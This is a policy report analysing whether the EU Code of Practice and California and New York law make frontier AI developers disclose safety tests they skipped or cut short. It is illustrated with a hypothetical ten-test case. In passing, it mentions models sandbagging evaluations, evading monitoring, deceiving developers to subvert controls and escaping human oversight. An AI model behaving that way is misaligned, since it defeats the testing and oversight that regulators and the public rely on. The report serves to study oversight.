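# Legal requirements to report which safety tests a frontier AI model did and did not undergo

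## Test coverage, omissions and the laws that apply

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing one, a developer normally tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping the developer's control. Until recently, developers decided which of these tests to run and how much to publish about them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have narrowed that freedom, and each makes developers report something about their safety testing. It is much less clear whether any of them makes developers disclose tests they cut short or never ran.

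### What a safety evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the term covers a range of methods for assessing a model's risks. The methods in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) vary widely in the time and effort they take. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark in an afternoon. In red teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards and obtain forbidden answers. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, by comparing volunteers who use the model with volunteers who don't. Such a study can take weeks, so it is probably the kind of test most likely to be skipped when a release date is close.

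Every result also depends on the test conditions and the version of the model tested. A tester who gives the model few attempts, no software tools or too little computing time may record a failure where a better-equipped user would succeed. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. Testers may also have worked on an early copy of the model, or on one with all its safeguards switched on, and neither shows exactly how the released model will behave when users attack it.

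Test coverage means which risks, model versions and conditions a developer tested, out of those that it planned to test or that were relevant. An omission is a planned or relevant test that the developer did not run, cut short, or ran and then left out of its report. Both definitions include relevant tests because a developer that runs every test it planned may still have ignored most of the dangers. Developers that sign the EU Code have less freedom to choose which risks they assess. As CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained, they must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

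### Why a list of results can mislead

A list of test results can mislead readers if it doesn't show which tests were not run. For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous ability. Exactly one of ten possible tests would catch it, and the reader has no idea which. If all ten tests come back clean, the chance drops to zero. If only seven tests were run and all came back clean, it drops to about 7%, but a reader who mistakes those seven for the full set will think it is zero.

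Even the 7% figure is right only if the three missing tests are missing for reasons unrelated to the model. If the developer dropped one because the early runs looked bad, the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher, and a reader could not tell this from the seven published results.

A test that stops early causes a similar but less visible problem. Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack once in every hundred attempts. Testers would have about a 2% chance of never seeing it succeed in 400 independent attempts, but about a 37% chance in 100. A report could describe either result as "no successful attacks", and readers couldn't tell the two tests apart unless the developer gave the number of attempts planned and completed.

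It is hard to know how common such gaps are, for much the same reason. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. The figure dates from 2025, before the rules now in force took effect. It also counts only firms that reported such testing, so an outsider cannot tell whether each of the others tested without reporting it or did not test at all.

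### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law about safety testing can impose several different duties, and a developer can meet one while breaching another.

The most basic duty is to run tests. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale harms that such models could cause. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that neither state law explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing a developer must do to comply.

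A duty to report results covers only the tests a developer ran. A developer that ran two tests and described both honestly has met this duty as fully as one that ran fifty and did the same. This duty is the easiest to mistake for a stronger one, because a long document full of results looks like a complete account of the testing.

A duty to report omissions would require the developer to state which tests it did not run or did not finish, and why. This duty needs a baseline for what counts as an omission, which could be the developer's own plan, a set of risks that the law names, or common practice among comparable firms. If the baseline is the developer's own plan, the developer can avoid omissions by planning fewer tests.

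Both state laws also require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, the documents that set out their approach to severe risks. How much this requires depends on the wording. A promise of "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to breach than a promise to run an uplift study before every release. The duty to comply does not, by itself, require developers to tell anyone when they depart from their frameworks. The EU Code goes further by requiring developers that sign it to review their frameworks periodically and record any departures and the reasons for them. But a developer can skip a test without departing from its framework if the framework never promised that test.

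### The three instruments

**The EU Code of Practice** is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, of which only Safety and Security matters here. That chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). There is no revenue test, though the Code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways. Signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers must show it some other way. As of July 2025, Meta had said it would not sign, and OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support. CSET wrote that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance. According to the Code, however, adherence is not "conclusive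 evidence" of compliance. Signatories send their reports on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and the public gets summaries at most.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Enforcement began on that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. According to the Commission's announcement, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which govern particular uses of AI, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or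 from 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

**California's SB 53**, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its definitions, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cover models trained above a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates,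 revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. (Gluck says every frontier developer must provide the summaries, but both state laws require them only from large ones.) The disclosures are mainly for the public. A frontier developer must post a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

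**New York's RAISE Act** is also a binding statute, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended one on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, including the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its territorial reach is narrower on paper, since the text on the New York State Senate website covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. As in California, developers publish their transparency reports online, but they send the confidential summaries on internal use to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes'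 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by the day the law takes effect.

The EU rules cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but neither state law does. The laws also address different harms. California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Harmful manipulation is not on that list, but it is one of the four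 risks that signatories to the EU Code must always assess. A missing manipulation test could therefore be an omission under the Code, but probably not under either state law.

### A ten-test case

A hypothetical case illustrates the four duties. A developer with annual revenue well above $500 million has signed the EU Code. It trains a new model with more than 10^26 operations and plans to release it in the EU, California and New York in March 2027. Before testing starts, its safety team lists ten tests. All ten concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which all three instruments cover.

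The team finishes seven of the tests, and in each the model stays below the level of ability at which the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. The other three go as follows:

- **The hacking test** was to have 400 runs. The team stops it after 100, a quarter of the total, with no successful attack so far.
- **The uplift study** was to compare volunteers working on a biology task with and without the model. The team drops it for lack of time before recruiting anyone.
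- **The outside test** was to have an independent evaluator check whether the model tries to get around human oversight. The developer gives no outside evaluator access to the model, so the team drops this test too.

The developer releases the model on the planned date.

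## What the EU Code of Practice makes a developer report

The Code is only one way to comply with the AI Act, so whether the developer in the ten-test case must tell EU regulators about the gaps in its testing depends first on the Act itself. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must document the model's testing process and evaluation results, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to run evaluations using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 55*.

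The Act doesn't name any particular test. *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, describes the duty as performing the "necessary" evaluations, especially before a model's first release. *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the documentation. For models with systemic risk, these include a detailed description of the provider's "evaluation strategies", with the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations.

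"Strategies" is probably the most useful word in the Act for identifying tests that a provider left out. A provider whose strategy was to run ten tests might have to describe all ten, even if it finished only seven. But the word can also mean the approach behind the tests that the provider did run, and a provider that wanted to conceal omissions would presumably choose that reading. On either reading, the AI Office has to request the documentation to see it.

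### Which tests the Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of the field, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The evaluations must suit the model and the risk, and they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The measure's example methods include benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it). Because these are only examples, a signatory that never runs an uplift study has not necessarily breached the measure.

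Signatories have less choice about which risks to test for. They must evaluate a model for every systemic risk they identify, and they must always assess the four listed in Appendix 1.4, which include harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, starting from examples such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and threats to democratic processes.

A Model Report with no manipulation test would therefore be obviously incomplete. A weak manipulation test would be harder to spot, because developers and regulators still seem to be working out what a good one looks like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* described a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. The topics included how companies should identify manipulation scenarios.

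Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests. Results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity), representative of how the model behaves outside it (external validity), and reproducible. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions among the ways to show internal validity. Testers must also draw out the model's full capabilities. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in normal use. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

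The appendix also covers the access, computing power and time that testers need. Suitable access can include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, and testers need enough computing power for long runs and re-runs. The Code says that at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", but it introduces this figure with "For example", so 20 days is a guideline and not a legal minimum. A developer that allowed five days would not automatically be in breach, though it would need to justify the shorter period if the AI Office asked. The lighter tests that signatories run at intervals during development don't have to meet the Appendix 3 standard.

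### What goes into the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory writes a Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model, including each version offered and how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions in which that conclusion would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. Measure 7.5 requires information about wider changes that the AI Office should know about, such as a training technique that makes models much more capable. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

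The test results come under Measure 7.3, and four of its items matter most here.

Item (e) of point 1 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" that stem from the model. The signatory must also describe the tasks in each evaluation, how it conducted the evaluation, how it scored the answers and how it drew out the model's abilities. It must compare the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where there are any. A reader should be able to tell whether a low score came from the version that customers will use or from one with extra safeguards. The Code therefore comes fairly close to requiring a full account of which versions the signatory tested and under what conditions.

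Item (f) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample of five is likely to reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare success. Suppose a software tool failed in 30% of a model's attempts at a hacking task, making the model look weaker than it is. Five random samples would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of those failures. If the model had succeeded in 1% of its attempts, five samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a success. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring signatories to provide any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

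Item (g) requires a description of the access and other resources given to internal teams and outside evaluators. Under Appendix 3, those resources include time and computing power, so a report should show, for example, whether a team had three days with the model or 20. Outside evaluators may send this information straight to the AI Office, so the regulator can receive an account that the developer did not write. Item (h) applies when a signatory claims that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A signatory that makes this claim has lighter duties but must justify the claim against the criteria in Appendix 2.

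### Results that a developer could leave out

The weak point of item (e) is the word "relevant", which could describe either the evaluation or the result. If it describes the evaluation, a developer that runs a relevant hacking test must report everything the test produced, good and bad. If it describes the result, the developer can choose which of the test's results to report. The stricter reading seems better, because item (f) refers to "each relevant model evaluation", so the drafters were apparently thinking of whole evaluations as relevant or not.

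Even on the strict reading, a developer has some room to leave test results out of the Model Report. Suppose an early copy of a model scores above a risk tier for cyberattacks, and after further training a new copy scores below it. According to the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, "model" in a risk assessment includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. An abandoned training copy isn't clearly any of these, so the developer could leave out the early score. The AI Office could reply that the early score showed what the model was capable of, and that the extra training may have hidden the ability without removing it. It could also point to recital (i), under which signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The AI Office would probably have the stronger case, but it could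 make it only if it knew about the early score.

Other exclusions are easier to defend, such as leaving out the results of a run that crashed halfway or of a benchmark with a faulty answer key. But the developer makes these decisions by itself, and item (e) doesn't require it to list what it left out. It could therefore use a bug in the test as an excuse to discard a bad result.

Measure 10.1 provides a partial check. It requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the Code, including the results, whether or not the developer considers them relevant. If the AI Office asked for these records and compared them with the Model Report, it could see which results the developer had judged irrelevant. But the AI Office would need a reason to ask, and a developer could still argue that it ran a particular test for research and not, in the measure's words,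 "pursuant to this Chapter".

### Tests that never ran

No clause in the Code requires a developer to list tests it planned but did not run. Several clauses come close, and the most explicit of these concerns outside testers.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for similarly safe or safer models. The second is for a signatory that failed to find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Running out of time is not an exception. If no external evaluator took part, Measure 7.4(2) requires the signatory to show in the Model Report how it qualified for one of the exceptions.

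Measure 7.4(2) may also have a gap. Appendix 3.5 requires external testing for each systemic risk, but the duty to explain applies when "no independent external evaluator was involved". Under a literal reading, a developer that hired an outside team for biological risks and nobody for loss of control would owe no explanation, because one evaluator took part. A regulator could insist on an explanation for each risk, which would better fit the appendix's purpose, but a developer could still rely on the literal reading.

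Measure 1.3 requires signatories to record departures from their framework in an assessment, made at least every 12 months after release and sooner if they have reason to think they have materially departed from it. The assessment would cover a skipped test that the framework had promised, but Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of how the developer assesses risk, so many frameworks will probably never mention individual tests. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office automatically receives the framework and its updates, but not the assessment. A departure that led the developer to rewrite its framework should appear in the new version's changelog, but a one-off departure could stay in the company's files.

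The best argument for a general duty to report omissions rests on the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), which require the results of the risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". Seven clean results are less reassuring when three planned tests are missing, so the missing tests are surely relevant to understanding the seven. The glossary supports this argument by defining "including" as introducing a minimum, so a report may have to contain more than items (a) to (h), which follow that word.

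A developer's lawyer would object that the drafters explicitly required an explanation for missing outside evaluations and could have done the same for internal ones, but didn't. This objection is serious but doesn't quite defeat the argument, because a specific rule about outside evaluators can coexist with a general one about relevant information. Still, the general duty depends on three or four words at the head of a long list, so it is easy to overlook, and a developer could easily deny it in good faith.

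The Annex XI wording about strategies doesn't support the argument either. The Code's separate Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) names Measure 10.1 as the part of the Code that covers the annex's extra requirements for systemic-risk models. Measure 10.1 refers to evaluations "conducted", "including their results and strategies", so the strategies it covers are those of tests that took place. The same measure also requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and be ready to show them to the AI Office. Dropping a major test to meet a release date looks like a key decision, so an official who asked for the key decisions on testing should learn about it, provided that the company regarded it as one.

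### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives far more than the public. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report need only include the justification for release (Measure 7.2) and the wider changes in risk (Measure 7.5). The test results, which fall under Measure 7.3, can come with the full report. People could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the AI Office has the developer's reasons for releasing it but not the test results behind them.

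Signatories give the AI Office their Measure 10.1 records only on request. They must keep the detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model. They don't have to hold their records of key decisions in one place and may compile them when the office asks. That saves paperwork, but it also means a developer that skips a test might not write a clear explanation until long afterwards.

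Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and it may remove details to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. A published summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to name the tests that were run or those that were not. The developer need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

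Outsiders can also learn about a model by testing it themselves after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to run a test that the developer had skipped, but the evaluator would have to think of the test unprompted, and the model would already be on the market.

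### What changed from the third draft

An earlier version of the Code was stricter in some respects. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released for comment that March, contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. Under the draft's Commitment II.8, signatories would have reported on "the application of their Framework" to each model. Under the final Commitment 7, they report information about the model and about their risk assessment and mitigation. This small difference matters for reporting omissions, because an honest account of how a developer applied its framework would have to mention the steps it didn't follow. The final text moves that account to the internal assessment under Measure 1.3.

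The final chapter also omits a promise of regular contact. Under the third draft, signatories would have regularly notified the AI Office about how they were implementing the Code and offered clarifications on request, "including via further documentation or interviews". The final chapter still provides for documentation but no longer mentions interviews. An interview is a good way to find out about a missing test, since an official can ask the testers what they didn't finish.

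Staff who wanted to report such a test themselves also lost some protection. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final chapter by Samwald and colleagues instead gives non-retaliation as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

The draft commitment on outside testing contained only one exception, for models that were "sufficiently safe", and none for developers who searched for evaluators and failed to find them. But it left the details to a separate measure, so the commitment alone doesn't show that the draft was stricter. Both versions made publication conditional, though the final text is a little firmer because it specifies what signatories must summarise, while the draft referred only to "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks". None of the draft's commitments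 required developers to list tests they had planned but not run.

### Who has signed, and what the others owe

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the Model Report. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to Kroet, Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation.

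Many of the 21 may never have to write a Model Report. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They also warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", a phrase that neither article defines. It doesn't have to submit a Model Report in the Code's form, provide five random samples from each test, or explain under Measure 7.4(2) why it had no outside evaluators.

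On paper, that is a lighter burden. But in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission undertook to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory that left out something the Code doesn't clearly require, such as a list of dropped tests, could cite that undertaking in its defence. A non-signatory could not, so the Commission might well ask it harder questions. The Commission also gave an assurance, quoted in *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the law firm Covington, that until 2 August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

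According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. A review could add an explicit duty to report omitted tests, but the AI Office would then have to invite each signatory to sign the new version.

### The ten-test case under the Code

The developer in the ten-test case must include all the results from the seven finished tests in its Model Report, along with the methods and samples. The Code treats the three unfinished tests differently.

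**The hacking test** stopped after 100 of its 400 planned runs, without a successful attack. It belongs in the report because it produced results, and the developer could hardly describe how it conducted the test without giving the number of runs. It is unclear whether the developer must also say that it had planned 400. The completed number matters more for judging the risk. A hundred failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 3% at the 95% confidence level, while 400 would have ruled out anything above about 0.75%. The AI Office could calculate the 3% limit from the 100 runs alone and decide whether the sample was large enough for Appendix 3. But unless the developer disclosed the original plan, the AI Office wouldn't know that the test had stopped early and might not ask why.

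**The uplift study** never started, so it has no results and item (e) doesn't cover it. Measure 3.2 doesn't require uplift studies either. If the developer committed to one in its framework, it must record the departure at its next framework assessment. Otherwise, the argument for disclosure depends on the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), and the developer could leave the study out and believe it had complied. An official would most likely learn of the study by asking for the key decisions under Measure 10.1.

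**The missing external test** is the only omission on the team's list that the developer clearly must explain. No external evaluator had access to the model, so the developer has to show that it met one of the two exceptions. Neither applies if the model is more capable than its predecessors and the company never searched for an evaluator. Even an interim report should reveal the omission, because Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state whether external evaluators' input informed the decision to release. A single external test would not have been enough, because Appendix 3.5 requires external testing for every systemic risk.

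The plan itself had a larger gap, because all ten tests concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. None covered chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess. The developer didn't skip such tests, because it never planned them, but the AI Office could notice their absence by checking the Model Report against the list in Appendix 1.4. It has no such list to check for the uplift study. The public would have even less information, because a summary could state that the model stayed below every risk tier in testing without giving the number of tests.

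## What the California and New York statutes require

California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. This report can be much less detailed than the account of testing that the AI Office receives under the EU Code, but it is public, while the Code gives the public a summary at most. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so outside testing can begin before the report is published.

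The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which contains California's rules. New York's rules are in article 44-B of its General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) contains the amended text. The two laws describe the transparency report in almost the same words.

### What developers must publish

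Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must put seven items in its transparency report: the developer's web address, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns testing, so a company with revenue of $400 million could train a frontier model, run no safety tests and still publish a complete report.

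A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements

The developer can put all of this in a system card. California also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their disclosures. If leading developers began to list the tests they had skipped, California would be encouraging others to do the same, but nobody could penalise them for refusing.

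### Why a skipped test can go unmentioned

The summary of assessments covers only those "conducted pursuant to" the developer's framework, so it need not mention a planned biology test that the developer never ran. The summary of results covers the same assessments. The summary of "other steps" covers those "taken" to fulfil the framework, and skipping a test isn't such a step. A developer could therefore skip half its planned tests and still write all three summaries in full.

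Outside testing is the exception. If no third party was involved, a large developer arguably still has to say so, because a report that left out the extent of third-party involvement would be incomplete. But the developer doesn't have to explain why nobody outside tested the model, and one sentence covering every risk would probably be enough.

Tests that were cut short can go unreported for another reason, which is that neither law defines "assessment". Both use the word for the process of deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and that decision normally draws on several tests. A developer could treat all its testing for biological weapons risk as one assessment and write that benchmarks and expert red teaming had placed the model below the relevant threshold. Readers would not learn how many benchmarks it had run or how long the red team had worked.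 Neither law requires all relevant results or five random samples from each evaluation, both of which the Code requires.

California's lawmakers seem to have chosen this low level of detail. According to the California Legislature's summary of an earlier draft, the report would have covered the risk assessments the developer used during development and whether the model had reached any of its risk thresholds. The final law requires only summaries and doesn't mention thresholds in this context. Business groups welcomed the change to summaries in a letter included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

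A developer may not have to report every test it completed. If it ran a test for research, it could claim that it hadn't acted "pursuant to" its framework. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a test of how much a model helps a human hacker might not count as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 could be read to impose a wider duty. Courts must construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for "timely and accurate information". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, so a developer that doesn't assess such a risk would presumably have to say so. The committee also compared the reports with the history of the tobacco industry, which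 concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

This argument is probably too weak to cover a skipped test. The committee was describing the framework and the report together, and a framework could explain "whether and how" a developer assesses risks in a general passage that doesn't mention any particular model. Unlike the tobacco companies, which hid findings they had, a developer that skips a test has no findings to hide. A court can read "conducted" generously, but applying it to a test that never ran would reverse the word's meaning. The argument is stronger for a test that stopped early, because the developer has results and could describe them so that the test looks complete.

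### The duty to follow one's own framework

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law in both states, so skipping a promised test can be illegal even where the developer has no duty to report skipping it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them".

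The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties. The framework doesn't have to name any specific tests. Because developers can be penalized for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to make fewer precise commitments.

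Developers can also change their frameworks, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer deletes its promise of an uplift study on 1 March, releases a model without one on 10 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It could claim that it complied with the framework in force at release. The attorney general could reply that the law requires developers to comply with and publish the same document, so the published version binds them until they publish another. The attorney general's reading seems better, because otherwise nobody outside the company could rely on a published framework. On either reading, if the change was material, the public would learn within a month that the developer had dropped the promise.

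Unlike the Code, the two states' statutes don't require developers to record departures from their frameworks, but a reader can compare the promises in a framework with the steps described in the transparency report. If a developer promises an uplift study in its framework and doesn't mention one in its report, it may have skipped the study, or it may have run the study and left it out of a short summary. The omission gives the attorney general a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach.

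### False and misleading statements

Both states ban all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk, though only large developers face a civil penalty. Large developers also must not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The bans aren't limited to the transparency report, so they should also cover a blog post, a press release or a confidential summary for regulators.

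A ban on misleading statements may or may not help reveal a skipped test, depending on what the developer writes. "We completed every evaluation that our framework requires" is false if the developer skipped one of them. "The model stayed below every threshold in our testing" may be literally true, but it could mislead if the skipped tests were the ones most likely to show a dangerous ability. A list of seven finished tests and their results, with no claim that the list is complete, is probably lawful even if the developer had planned ten.

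Neither law defines "materially". A sensible test would be whether the missing information would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk, and three missing tests out of ten could well do that. But the attorney general would still need to identify a statement that misled people, because neither law bans silence in itself. A detailed report is therefore slightly riskier for the developer than a vague one, because it gives an investigator more statements to check, any of which might be wrong.

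Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. If the safety team mistakenly tells the press office that a test finished, and the press office checks the test log before repeating this, the developer has a good defence. If nobody checked a log that plainly showed the test hadn't finished, the statement may have been honest but probably wasn't reasonable. An executive who knew about the missing test could not rely on good faith.

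### Redactions and confidential summaries

A developer may redact information from a document that either law requires it to publish in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It can't redact a sentence such as "we did not complete the uplift study" merely because the sentence reveals a missed deadline or an embarrassing result.

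The developer can, however, leave a study out of its summary from the start. It then has nothing to redact, because the redaction rule applies to information that the developer removes from a document. The rule is most useful where a developer has written a full internal report and publishes a shortened version with marked gaps. Readers can then see that something is missing, and the attorney general knows that a complete copy should exist. Business groups objected even to this rule, arguing in their September 2025 letter that lawmakers should exempt sensitive information from disclosure altogether, which would have removed the need to justify redactions.

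Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. For example, a model used to write code or run experiments inside the company could try to get around the people overseeing it. The summaries matter because transparency reports cover only released models, while the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public.

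An official could compare the summaries with the transparency report that follows. If the developer told the office in January that an internal copy of a model had performed worryingly well at evading monitoring, and the report in March did not include any such test, the official could ask why. But the requirement to summarise "any assessment" gives a developer that made none nothing to summarise. Its framework must still describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so many consecutive quarters without an assessment would look odd. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

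Reports of safety incidents are unlikely to reveal much about testing. Both laws require developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This requirement does not apply to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

### Where New York differs

New York copied most of California's text but changed several provisions that affect test coverage.

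| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Sharing of internal-use summaries | No express power to pass them to other agencies | The office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
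| Best practice | Encourages developers to match or exceed it | No equivalent |
| Interpretation | Directs courts to construe the law liberally | No equivalent |
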